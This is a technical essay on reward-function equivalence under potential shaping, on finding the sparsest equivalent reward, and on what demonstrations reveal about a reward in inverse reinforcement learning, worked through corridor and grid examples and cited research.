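We could try every set of |S| independent equations, solve each set for Φ and count the zeros in the resulting reward. The sparsest equivalent must be among the results, because if its zeros did not determine Φ, we could adjust Φ until another entry became zero. The corridor has at most 20 such sets, but with 100 states and five actions there are more than 10^107 candidates.

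The underlying problem is to satisfy as many equations as possible in a linear system that has no exact solution. *Almost Consistent Systems of Linear Equations* (Dabrowski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in general. It is NP-hard even when each equation has at most two unknowns, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every input. For that case, the paper gives an algorithm whose running time is 2^{O(k log k)} times a polynomial in the size of the system, where k is the number of equations left unsatisfied.

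This result applies to shaping when the reward is written on transitions, because each entry then gives an equation with only two unknowns, Φ(s) and Φ(s'). Here k is the number of nonzero entries in the sparsest equivalent reward, so exact search is most feasible when a very sparse equivalent exists, which is also when finding it is most useful. A reward on state-action pairs averages over next states, so random outcomes can put three or more unknowns in an equation. Dabrowski and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no comparable algorithm exists for linear systems with that many unknowns per equation. But their hardness results are for linear systems in general, and shaping equations have a special form that might make the problem easier.

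### Replacing the count with the L1 norm

The usual workaround is to minimise the L1 norm instead. This is a linear program in which each entry has a variable t that bounds its absolute value from above, and the objective is to minimise the sum of these bounds. For the corridor, the program has nine variables (three potentials and six bounds). Standard software can solve far larger programs.

Minimising the L1 norm sometimes finds the sparsest vector exactly. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, prove a theorem of this kind for error-correcting codes. A sender encodes a message f of n numbers as a longer list Af of m numbers. Some of these suffer arbitrary errors on the way, and the receiver gets

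y = Af + e

where e is zero except at the corrupted positions. To recover the message, the receiver looks for the g that minimises the L1 norm of y − Ag.

Undoing a shaping term has the same form. The dense reward is y, the shaping term is Af, and the hidden sparse reward corresponds to the errors e. Someone simplifying a reward keeps e and discards the potential f, which corresponds to the message a receiver would keep.

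Candes and Tao prove that the method recovers f exactly if the errors are few enough and the code meets a condition called restricted isometry. Roughly, the condition is that any few columns of a matrix that cancels A, leaving only the effect of the errors, are nearly perpendicular to each other. Random codes meet the condition with very high probability, but the proven bounds allow for only a few errors per ten thousand entries. In numerical experiments, however, the method recovered the message with up to about 17% of the entries corrupted when m = 2n and about 34% when m = 4n.

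These percentages don't apply to shaping. The matrix of shaping equations is far from random, since changing the potential of one state affects only the rewards for moves into and out of that state.

For a generic reward, some equivalent reward minimizes both the L1 norm and the L0 count. The linear program always has an optimal solution with at least |S| zeros, and no equivalent of a generic reward has more than |S|. The two minimizations can fail to share a solution only when the class contains a reward with more than |S| zeros.

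### Where the two disagree

In the three-state corridor, minimising the L1 norm does not recover the sparse reward. The arrival reward has one nonzero entry and an L1 norm of 1. Its advantage form, which comes from shaping with Φ = V\*, has three nonzero entries (−0.081, −0.171 and −0.19) but an L1 norm of only 0.442.

We can find how this depends on the length of the corridor by minimising over Φ one state at a time. Let there be n states before the goal, and let cₖ be the smallest L1 norm of the reward entries for moves among states 1 to k when Φ(k) = 1. Scaling the potential scales these entries by the same factor, so the smallest norm for Φ(k) = x is cₖ|x|.

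In state 1 the only such move is bumping into the wall, which earns 0.9Φ(1) − Φ(1), so c₁ = 0.1. Now add state k + 1, with Φ(k + 1) = 1, and write x for Φ(k). The two new moves run between states k and k + 1, and the total is

cₖ|x| + |0.9 − x| + |0.9x − 1|

Between x = 0 and x = 0.9 this changes at a rate of cₖ − 1.9, which is negative as long as cₖ is below 1.9. Beyond 0.9 it rises. The minimum is therefore at x = 0.9, where the move to the right has a reward of exactly zero, and

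cₖ₊₁ = 0.9cₖ + 0.19

Starting from 0.1, this gives cₙ = 1.9 − 1.8 × 0.9^(n−1), which never reaches 1.9.

The move into G has shaped reward 1 − Φ(n), so the last step is to minimise |1 − x| + cₙ|x| over x = Φ(n). If cₙ is below 1, the best choice is x = 1, and working back through the corridor gives Φ = V\* and the advantage form. If cₙ is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, which makes the whole potential zero and leaves the arrival reward unchanged.

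| States before the goal | L0 count of the advantage form | Its L1 norm | Reward with the smallest L1 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0.442 | Advantage form |
| 5 | 5 | 0.719 | Advantage form |
| 7 | 7 | 0.943 | Advantage form |
| 8 | 8 | 1.039 | Arrival reward |
| 20 | 20 | 1.657 | Arrival reward |

At n = 7, only one of the 14 entries of the arrival reward is nonzero, about 7%, yet an equivalent reward with seven nonzero entries has a smaller L1 norm. With a random code of the same proportions (m = 2n), L1 minimisation would easily recover a vector this sparse. It fails here because V\* changes slowly along the corridor, so shaping with it removes an entry of 1 and adds only small entries elsewhere.

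For a general discount factor, the same steps give cₙ = 1 + γ − 2γⁿ. This is above 1 when γ^(n−1) is below 1/2, which means that the goal's reward, discounted back to the far end of the corridor, is less than half its full value. With γ = 0.99, minimising the L1 norm recovers the sparse reward only if the corridor has at least 70 states.

More bad moves favour the sparse reward. If every state also has a "wait" action with zero reward, the advantage form gets an extra negative entry in each state, and the switch comes at n = 5 instead of n = 8. The difference is larger on a 10 × 10 grid with γ = 0.9, where the agent can move to a neighbouring square or stay put, and the episode ends at a goal in one corner. A reward of 1 for each of the two moves into the goal has an L1 norm of 2, while its advantage form has a norm of about 21.

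Minimising the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, doesn't help either. Jenner and colleagues show that each shaping class has exactly one member with the smallest L2 norm. If all transitions have equal weight, this member's total reward on moves out of a state equals γ times its total on moves into that state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the smallest member is still unique when the class also includes S'-redistribution. Because it is unique, this member is a convenient canonical form for comparing rewards, but it is usually dense. In the three-state corridor, with Φ(G) = 0, all six of its entries are nonzero, ranging from about −0.114 to 0.047. The same class has an L1-smallest member with three nonzero entries and a sparsest member with one.

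### Recovering a hidden reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried this kind of simplification to help people check a learned reward before training an agent on it. They searched for the simplest equivalent reward and plotted that instead of the learned one. The method only needs to evaluate the learned reward, so it works regardless of the reward's internal structure.

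They counted rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, because this relation holds for any transition probabilities. To measure simplicity, they used four cost functions. Two encourage sparsity: the average of |r| over transitions (the L1 norm up to a constant) and the average of log(1 + |r|). The other two encourage smoothness by applying the same functions to the difference between the rewards of successive transitions. They ruled out the L0 count because gradient descent can't minimise it, and because noise usually keeps a learned reward from being exactly equivalent to a sparse one.

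Compared with the L1 norm, the logarithm penalises one large entry less relative to several small ones. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, it ranks the arrival reward ahead of the advantage form from n = 6, whereas the L1 norm does so from n = 8. Unlike the rankings from the other two measures, the logarithm's ranking also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 100 puts the arrival reward ahead even at n = 3.

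The smoothest equivalent of a reward can be dense. The arrival reward is equivalent to a reward of −1/9 for every move. This reward never changes from one step to the next, so its smoothness cost is zero, the lowest possible, even though all six entries are nonzero. Jenner and Gleave regard sparsity and smoothness as two ways for a reward to be easy to understand, without claiming that either is necessary, and suggest showing the user several simplified versions.

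Their first experiments used a 10 × 10 grid and represented the potential as a separate number for each square. In the Goal environment, the original reward is 1 on a square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. In the Path environment, the reward favours a diagonal route to the goal. They disguised each reward with three potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), its negative, and a random potential. The disguised rewards were hard to read. After minimisation, the rewards in both environments came out close to the originals. The L1 and logarithmic versions gave very similar results.

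The Path result shows that the method isn't restricted to sparse rewards. The original Path reward is dense and has a fairly high L1 cost, but the disguised versions have an even higher one. Both tests favoured the method, however, because each disguised reward was built as an exact shaped version of a simple reward.

Learned rewards had no such guarantee. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for the same two tasks with two methods. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learned from an expert policy's demonstrations, while the other method learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, ranked using the original reward. The rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, although the goal square tended to stand out a little more. The AIRL rewards were even further from the original, and shaping couldn't remove the difference.

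They infer that the learned rewards are not merely complicated shaped versions of the true reward. The counting argument supports this. Independent noise on every entry makes a reward generic, and with five moves per square, shaping can then set only about a fifth of the entries to zero. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that reward learning often produces models significantly different from what the user wants. The failure to simplify is weaker evidence for that, because a reward can be outside the true reward's shaping class and still have the same optimal policy. For example, adding small independent noise to the entries of the corridor's arrival reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but with probability 1 it raises the smallest L0 count in the reward's shaping class from 1 to 3.

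Allowing other changes besides shaping could remove more of the noise. But Jenner and Gleave point out that the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies from the learned reward under some transition probabilities. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will use the reward in a changed environment.

### Mountain car

Their other environment was mountain car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. It has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time along expert trajectories and minimised the objective on transitions sampled from such trajectories. A simplified reward may therefore be more complicated where the expert never goes.

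They learned one reward from preferences simulated with the true reward. They learned another from preferences simulated with the true reward after shaping it with the optimal value function, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Simplification made both learned rewards much easier to read, especially the second, though they were still noisy. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

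They also ran the method on shaped versions of the true mountain-car reward, with no learning involved. For two linear potentials, the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant. For a more complex potential, the result was still much simpler than the input, and the logarithmic version did better than L1. Since the method could remove shaping when shaping was the only complication, they conclude that the remaining noise in the learned rewards is probably real error. This control supports the inference better than a poor plot alone would, but it can't rule out that the optimiser works less well on noisy rewards.

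### Later work

Recent surveys suggest that the approach has not become routine. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends plotting an equivalent reward to evaluate a reward model, citing Jenner and Gleave. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that train language models from rewards, still lists the interpretability of reward models as an open problem, because most output a number without an explanation.

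*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for simplicity inside the reward model. It passes the model's internal activations through a network that re-expresses them as features, few of which are active at a time. Users can then see which features contributed to a score and change those features' weights. The features are sparse, but the scores can still be nonzero for every input.

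Such breakdowns need testing. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the scores of two reward models for language models into contributions from their internal parts, then intervened on the parts to measure their effects. The sizes of the contributions did not predict the effects, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. A shaped reward avoids this particular problem because the algebra guarantees that it has the same optimal policies as the original.

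Designers who write rewards by hand face a related choice. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a thesis, compares types of reward on whether they preserve the optimal policy, are easy to understand and give the agent useful guidance. According to the thesis, potential shaping preserves the optimal policy and gives useful guidance, but the result is dense and hard to interpret because every state-action pair gets a value. That is true of most potentials, but exact shaping with V\* leaves a zero for at least one action in every state. A small error in V\* is enough to remove those zeros.

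## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Jenner and Gleave knew which reward they had disguised, so they could check whether simplification recovered it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer sees only the environment and the agent's behaviour, and so has no known reward to check against. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the examples of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse and a marketer who watches visitors to a website.

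The observer can estimate the agent's policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state. With unlimited data the estimate becomes exact in every state the agent keeps visiting. But many rewards fit even an exactly known policy, so the answer to an IRL problem is a set of rewards. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized this set for a finite MDP. They call its size "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for every IRL method they propose.

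### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Suppose the agent receives R(s) whenever it acts from state s. Write P_a for the matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is p(s'|s,a), and P_π for the matrix we get by taking, in each row, the action that the policy π chooses there. The expected returns from following π form a vector V that satisfies V = R + γP_πV, so

V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

An agent that takes action a once and follows π afterwards gets R + γP_aV. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation improves on it in any state:

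R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV for every action a

The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels, which is also how the proof in the lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begins. Dividing by γ and inserting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

The condition is the same if the agent receives R(s) on arriving in s, which suits the corridor better. For the policy "always go right", it amounts to one inequality per state:

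- State 1: 0.081 R(G) + 0.09 R(3) + 0.1 R(2) − R(1) ≥ 0
- State 2: 0.171 R(G) + 0.19 R(3) − 0.9 R(2) − R(1) ≥ 0
- State 3: 0.19 R(G) − 0.9 R(3) − R(2) ≥ 0

Each left-hand side measures how much better it is to go right than left. With a reward of 1 for G and 0 elsewhere, the three values are 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19, the same gaps as in the first table of advantages. A reward of −1 for arriving anywhere also satisfies all three inequalities. So does a reward of −1 for state 1 alone, although the agent is then indifferent between left and right in state 3.

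If R satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of R, and the sum of two solutions is also a solution. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. This cone always contains R = 0, under which every policy is optimal. In the corridor, it also contains a line through zero, because a reward of 1 for entering G and 0.1 for entering any other state makes all actions equally good. The observer can add any multiple of this reward, positive or negative, to any solution and get another solution.

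Inequalities cut away part of a space but usually leave a solid region. The corridor's state rewards have four entries, and the rewards that fit "always go right" fill a four-dimensional cone. If the reward can also depend on the action, fitting a policy is even easier. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 for every observed action and 0 for all others will always do. (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest that any positive amounts would work, but if the amounts differ too much, the agent may give up a small one to reach a state with a large one.)

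### What action probabilities add

An agent that always picks the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. Mistakes can supply the missing information if they become rarer as they become more costly. Maximum-entropy policies have this property. If the bonus for randomness is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), the policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

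Here Q and V include the entropy bonuses as well as the rewards. If λ = 1 and the corridor agent goes right with probability 0.8 in every state, then Q for going right exceeds Q for going left by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. An agent that always went right would reveal only that the difference isn't negative.

To see what this implies for the reward, take logarithms and write Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Rearranging gives

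r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything: for each function ν of the state, there is exactly one reward that has ν as its value function and π as its maximum-entropy policy, namely

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s')]

We can prove this by substituting ν for V in the equation the value function must satisfy, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum runs over the actions. Under this reward, r(s,a) + γE[ν(s')] equals log π(a|s) + ν(s), so the right-hand side becomes ν(s) + log Σ π(a|s), which is ν(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V = ν.

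The formula is potential shaping applied to the reward log π, with Φ = −ν. Action probabilities therefore determine a state-action reward only up to potential shaping. They determine the smallest L0 count among the equivalent rewards, but not the L0 count of the agent's actual reward.

The table gives three of the rewards that produce the 80% policy in the corridor, where ν(G) has to be zero.

| Move | ν = 0 | ν chosen to make right moves zero | ν chosen to make the reward depend on the state alone |
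| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, right | −0.223 | 0 | −1.918 |
| 2, right | −0.223 | 0 | −0.377 |
| 3, right | −0.223 | 0 | −1.763 |
| 1, left | −1.609 | −1.549 | −1.918 |
| 2, left | −1.609 | −1.730 | −0.377 |
| 3, left | −1.609 | −1.768 | −1.763 |

The L0 counts are 6, 3 and 6, and no amount of further data of this kind would favour one column over another.

Cao and colleagues explain the size of the set by counting. A reward on state-action pairs has |S||A| entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, which leaves |S| degrees of freedom in the reward. In the corridor, the reward has six entries and the policy supplies three independent numbers. This count assumes that the observer knows λ. Otherwise, log π is multiplied by an unknown factor, and the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

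They also demonstrate the ambiguity numerically. They generated a random MDP with 10 states and five actions, calculated the maximum-entropy policy for γ = 0.95, and then searched from six random starting points for a reward and a value function that would reproduce it. The learned rewards reproduced the policy's action probabilities to within about one part in ten thousand, but differed clearly from the true reward. Lack of data can't explain the difference, because the search used the exact policy and transition probabilities. By the counting argument, the policy leaves 10 of the reward's 50 degrees of freedom undetermined.

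This extra information depends on the model of mistakes. If a person goes left one time in five out of habit, or because the signs are confusing, the calculation still turns the 20% into a difference in value of 1.386, and the observer cannot tell from this policy alone that the choice had another cause.

### A second discount factor or environment

A single policy is not enough to separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes next, because Q combines the two. Observing a second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor can separate them. The simplest case is an agent with γ = 0, which ignores the future. In state 3 of the corridor, its log-odds of going right are r(3,right) − r(3,left). For an agent with γ = 0.9, the log-odds are the same difference minus 0.9V(2), because going left leads to state 2 and going right ends the episode. Comparing the two log-odds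 therefore gives V(2). The same comparison in state 1 then gives V(1), and in state 2 it gives V(3). With all three values known, the formula above yields all six reward entries.

In a task that never ends, the comparison gives only differences between values, so it can determine the reward only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward up to this constant whenever the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that amounts to potential shaping in both problems.

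A different discount factor alone doesn't always achieve this. Suppose an agent moves around a chessboard forever, and every move takes it to a square of the other colour. If we add 5 to the reward for each move from a black square, the agent collects this bonus on every second move whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't affect its behaviour under any discount factor. Watching the agent on a board where one of the moves leaves it in place would expose the difference, since it could then collect the bonus more often by staying on black squares.

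In their numerical example, Cao and colleagues added a second policy for γ = 0.25. The search now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. They attribute the remaining error to the optimisation. The large gap between the two discount factors helps. Cao and colleagues note that if the equations for the values are poorly conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. It may be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience, so the same person in two environments seems a more realistic source of data.

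A deadline can replace the second discount factor. With one step left, an agent weighs only immediate rewards and the value of the final state, so an observer who knows that value can infer the differences between the rewards. Earlier decisions then show how the agent values the states it could move to. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and colleagues on this case. If the reward does not change as the deadline approaches, moves are deterministic, and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, then its behaviour under a deadline of d + 1 steps or more determines the reward up to a constant.

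### Experiments that the observer chooses

An observer who can design the environment can learn a lot about an agent's reward, even if the agent never makes mistakes. Amin and Singh consider rewards on states in tasks that never end, and distinguish two sources of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity comes from the units in which reward is measured. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same behaviour as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every environment, because one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. "Experimental" ambiguity exists when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer used.

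Experiments can't remove the first kind of ambiguity. They also can't rule out a constant reward, since an agent that is indifferent between actions might do whatever the observer saw. Amin and Singh show that experiments can remove the second kind completely if the observer can choose any transition probabilities, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the observer must pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

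*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple construction for a related problem. A person has an unknown reward θ(s) between −1 and 1 for each state, and the observer can add a known task reward to it. One reference state has a reward of zero, and the person can never leave it. In every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state. Staying is worthwhile only if θ(s) plus the task reward is at least zero, so each demonstration shows whether θ(s) is above or below a threshold that the observer sets through the task reward.

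This allows a binary search in all states at once. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values, so seven are enough to determine every θ(s) to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the person weighs θ(s) against a task reward in known units, the demonstrations also determine the scale, which Amin and Singh had to leave undetermined.

Few observers have this much control. In a second version of the problem, someone else chooses the tasks, and the person gives a demonstration only when the learner's proposed policy falls short by more than ε. The learner may never identify θ, but Amin and colleagues prove that it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown reward components. The learner gains little information from a task that repeats earlier ones, but it can usually handle such a task already.

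### Restricting the form of the reward

The observer can assume more about the reward instead of collecting more data. A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. The two actions in a corridor state must then have the same reward, so the known log-odds give equations for ν. For the 80% policy, the only solution is the reward in the last column of the table, which is as dense as possible.

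Adversarial IRL, one of the methods that Jenner and Gleave tested, relies on this assumption for its guarantee of recovering the reward. Cao and colleagues find that the method's 2018 paper, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, does not state clearly enough what the agent's actions must make possible, and they give a precise condition. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When moves are deterministic and some state-only reward fits the policy, that reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

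The corridor meets this condition, but the chessboard doesn't because no square leads to both colours. When outcomes are random, linking the states isn't enough. If there is only one action and it can lead anywhere, all states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward because it has no choices. Cao and colleagues also require each state to have at least as many actions with sufficiently different outcomes as there are possible next states.

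The guarantee does not establish whether the true reward depends on the state alone. In the corridor, a state-only reward exists for every policy that gives both actions positive probability, so the data can never show that the assumption is false. With more actions per state, the equations outnumber the unknown values. If the assumption is false, then usually no state-only reward fits the policy, and the observer can detect the error.

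Another option is to assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown. In 2024, Mohamad Louai Shehab and colleagues gave linear-algebraic conditions for identifying rewards. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend such results from finite MDPs to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They assume a maximum-entropy agent and a fixed number of steps, and let the reward vary between steps.

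They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by changes to the reward in situations that have probability zero. A maximum-entropy agent gives every action some probability, so the environment and the starting state, not the reward, determine which situations these are. For example, an agent that starts in state 1 of the corridor can't be in state 3 on its first step, so the reward in state 3 on that step could be anything.

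With known features, the observer can determine all the weights unless some combination of the features is a shaping term (again ignoring situations with probability zero). Suppose that the observer of the corridor assumes a reward of g for entering G plus c for every move. The demonstrations provide three log-odds, but these determine only g − 9c, not g and c separately, because a reward of −1 per move is a shaped version of a reward of 9 for entering G. If the features are "entering G" and "choosing left" instead, no combination of them is a shaping term, so the observer can find both weights.

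Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also calculate that, for features whose weights are all identifiable, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This measure counts errors more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more. When moves are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Directions that amount to shaping have no effect on behaviour, so extra demonstrations never reduce the error there. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

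### When the ambiguity matters

Any reward that fits a maximum-entropy policy is enough to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, because every such reward produces exactly that policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore judge imitation by how closely the trajectories match and treat recovering the reward as a separate aim. When the task never changes, the learner doesn't even need a reward because, as Amin and colleagues point out, it can copy the first demonstration.

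Not every reward in Ng and Russell's cone reproduces the observed behaviour. The cone contains R = 0, under which every policy is optimal, so an agent trained on it might do anything. To reproduce the observed behaviour, the observer has to choose a reward that makes the observed policy the only optimal one.

A change in the environment can distinguish rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. The rewards in the first and last columns of the table both predict every observed action probability exactly, but they lead to different behaviour when the corridor's left and right controls are swapped again. Under the first reward, which is attached to the buttons, the agent still presses "right" 80% of the time, because log π produces the policy π under any transition probabilities. The agent therefore mostly walks away from the goal. Under the last reward, which depends only on where the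 agent is, it learns to press "left" and moves towards the goal 80% of the time.

Attaching the first reward to the resulting moves instead of the buttons would solve this problem, because the two rewards would then differ by shaping on transitions, which remains shaping when the dynamics change. It wouldn't help if a new door led from state 1 straight to G, because the demonstrations contain no such move and so don't constrain its reward.

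Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. People change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their past decisions may not predict their response. Predicting it requires knowing what they want. Amin and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety. In their example, a self-driving car gets a task reward for parallel parking, but the human passenger also cares about unstated principles, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. A reward that explains the passenger's behaviour in one task may leave out a principle that matters in the next.

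The ambiguity also matters when the reward is meant to explain why someone acts as they do. An agent that gets 9 for reaching the goal and an agent that loses 1 for every move behave identically in the corridor, including their mistakes. The first wants only to reach the goal, while the second dislikes every step, and an observer can't determine from the demonstrations which motive the agent has.

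## What ordinary sparsity penalties select

The usual sparsity penalties in IRL use the L1 norm instead of the L0 count, so they can favor a reward with more nonzero entries. In the corridor, the goal reward gives the agent 9 for reaching the goal, so it has one nonzero entry and an L1 norm of 9. The step cost takes away 1 for every move. It has six nonzero entries but an L1 norm of only 6, so an L1 penalty favors it over the goal reward.

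### A margin minus a penalty

The L1 penalty goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell needed a way to choose from the cone of rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Their linear program measures, in each state, the margin by which the observed action beats the next-best one. It adds up these margins and subtracts λ times the L1 norm:

maximise Σ_s margin(s) − λ‖R‖₁

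Every margin must be at least zero, which makes the observed policy optimal, and no entry of R may exceed a bound R_max in absolute value.

The argument for the penalty is brief. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* presents the margin and the penalty as intuitive heuristics and adds that Ng and Russell allowed for other useful ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates the program for modern software and reports a belief that the reward should be as sparse as possible, but does not defend it.

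A larger λ gives a simpler reward, up to a point. Zhu and colleagues prove that once λ reaches a critical value, R = 0 is an optimal solution. To get what they call the "simplest" reward, they recommend searching for this value by repeated halving and setting λ just below it.

We can work out what this advice selects in the corridor when the agent receives R(s) on arriving in s. Adding the three margins from the previous section gives

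0.442 R(G) − 0.62 R(3) − 1.8 R(2) − 2 R(1)

Each entry contributes separately. If its coefficient exceeds λ in absolute value, the entry goes to the bound, and otherwise it stays at zero. All the resulting rewards satisfy the constraints.

| λ | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) | R(G) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.442 | −R_max | −R_max | −R_max | R_max |
| 0.442 to 0.62 | −R_max | −R_max | −R_max | 0 |
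| 0.62 to 1.8 | −R_max | −R_max | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −R_max | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of λ selects the arrival reward. As λ rises, the reward for G is the first entry to disappear, because it adds least to the margins. Just below the critical value of 2, the program returns only a penalty for state 1. This reward is as sparse as the arrival reward, but it has the opposite sign and is at the other end of the corridor. It also makes left and right equally good in state 3, so an agent trained on it might never enter G.

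Zhu and colleagues mention that a user who knows the rewards are nonnegative can add this as a constraint. In the corridor, the program then returns R_max for G and zero elsewhere whenever λ is below 0.442. This includes λ = 0, so with the constraint, the program finds the sparse reward even without a penalty.

In their own test, on a 16 × 16 grid with λ = 2, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean they were proportional). The recovered reward's optimal policy matched the true one in 94% of states. The constraints make the observed policy optimal in every state, so the other 6% are probably ties, like the one in state 3 of the corridor. This result is much better than the corridor's, but a single grid can't show how often the penalty finds the right reward.

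### A fixed margin

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) see the two parts of Ng and Russell's objective as choices that give the program a unique solution. They propose instead minimising ‖R‖₁ subject to every margin being at least 1. This is a form of support vector machine, a standard method for separating groups of points. The minimum margin rules out both R = 0 and ties.

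They give two reasons for minimising the L1 norm. First, it promotes sparse rewards, which fits the idea of simplicity. Second, it limits the effect of errors in the transition probabilities, which the observer usually has to estimate. Each margin is a weighted sum of the reward's entries, with weights that come from the transition probabilities. If no weight is wrong by more than ε, no margin is wrong by more than ε‖R‖₁, so a small norm keeps estimation errors from turning a positive margin negative.

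For the corridor, the solution is −1.1 for arriving in state 1, −1 for arriving in state 2, and zero for state 3 and G. Its L1 norm is 2.1. A reward for G alone would have to be about 12.3 to produce a margin of 1 in state 1. The program therefore selects two small entries over one large one, so its solution has a higher L0 count than the arrival reward.

Komanduru and Honorio's second reason supports this choice. The two-entry reward keeps the observed policy optimal as long as no weight is off by more than 0.48, while the single reward for G does so only for errors up to 0.08. This is a good reason to use the two-entry reward to reproduce the policy, but it is not evidence of which reward the agent has.

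Their guarantee is also about the policy. Suppose some reward with norm 1 makes every margin at least β. For n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are then enough that the recovered reward very probably makes the observed policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. The required number of samples also scales as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

They tested this on randomly generated MDPs with γ = 0.1, where the factor is only about 1.5. Success meant that the observed policy was optimal under the true transition probabilities. Their method's success rate reached almost 100% soon after the number of samples that the theorem requires, while Ng and Russell's program did much worse. Ties are a likely cause, since even a tiny error can make a margin of zero negative.

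The guarantee doesn't extend to a changed environment. Suppose the corridor agent gains a third action, "wait", which keeps it in the same state. Under the two-entry reward, waiting in state 3 earns zero forever, which is as good as entering G. An agent with the arrival reward would still go straight to G.

### Scale, base value and form

Doubling a reward doubles its norm but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a penalty on its own would shrink the reward to zero. In Ng and Russell's program, doubling the reward also doubles the margins, and so the whole objective. If the objective is positive, only the bound R_max stops the reward from growing, which is why every nonzero entry in the table is at the bound. Zhu and colleagues point out that R_max does not affect which entries are nonzero, so users can set it to any positive number. Komanduru and Honorio's program fixes the scale by requiring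 a margin of 1.

A zero reward can also mean that the model doesn't fit. Zhu and colleagues warn that the program will probably return R = 0 if the expert pursues conflicting goals in turn. In their example, a snake chases a target that jumps to a random place after each catch. They split the demonstration at each jump and fit a separate reward to each piece.

The L1 norm also depends on the base value. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes no margin but changes the norm. Among rewards that differ only by a constant, the norm is smallest when the median entry is zero. Suppose a robot moves among ten rooms forever, earning −1 for each visit to six of them and 0 for each visit to the other four. The norm is 6. Adding 1 to every reward changes these values to 0 and 1, which lowers the norm to 4. The robot behaves the same way under both rewards, but we would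 describe it as avoiding six rooms under the first and seeking out four under the second.

Because the corridor ends, adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy there. Shaping with the same potential in states 1, 2 and 3 preserves the optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, it can turn the arrival reward into −0.1 for arriving in any of these states and 0 for arriving in G. This raises the L0 count from 1 to 3 but lowers the L1 norm from 1 to 0.3. The original reward for G has the smaller L1 norm only if there are more than ten states before the goal.

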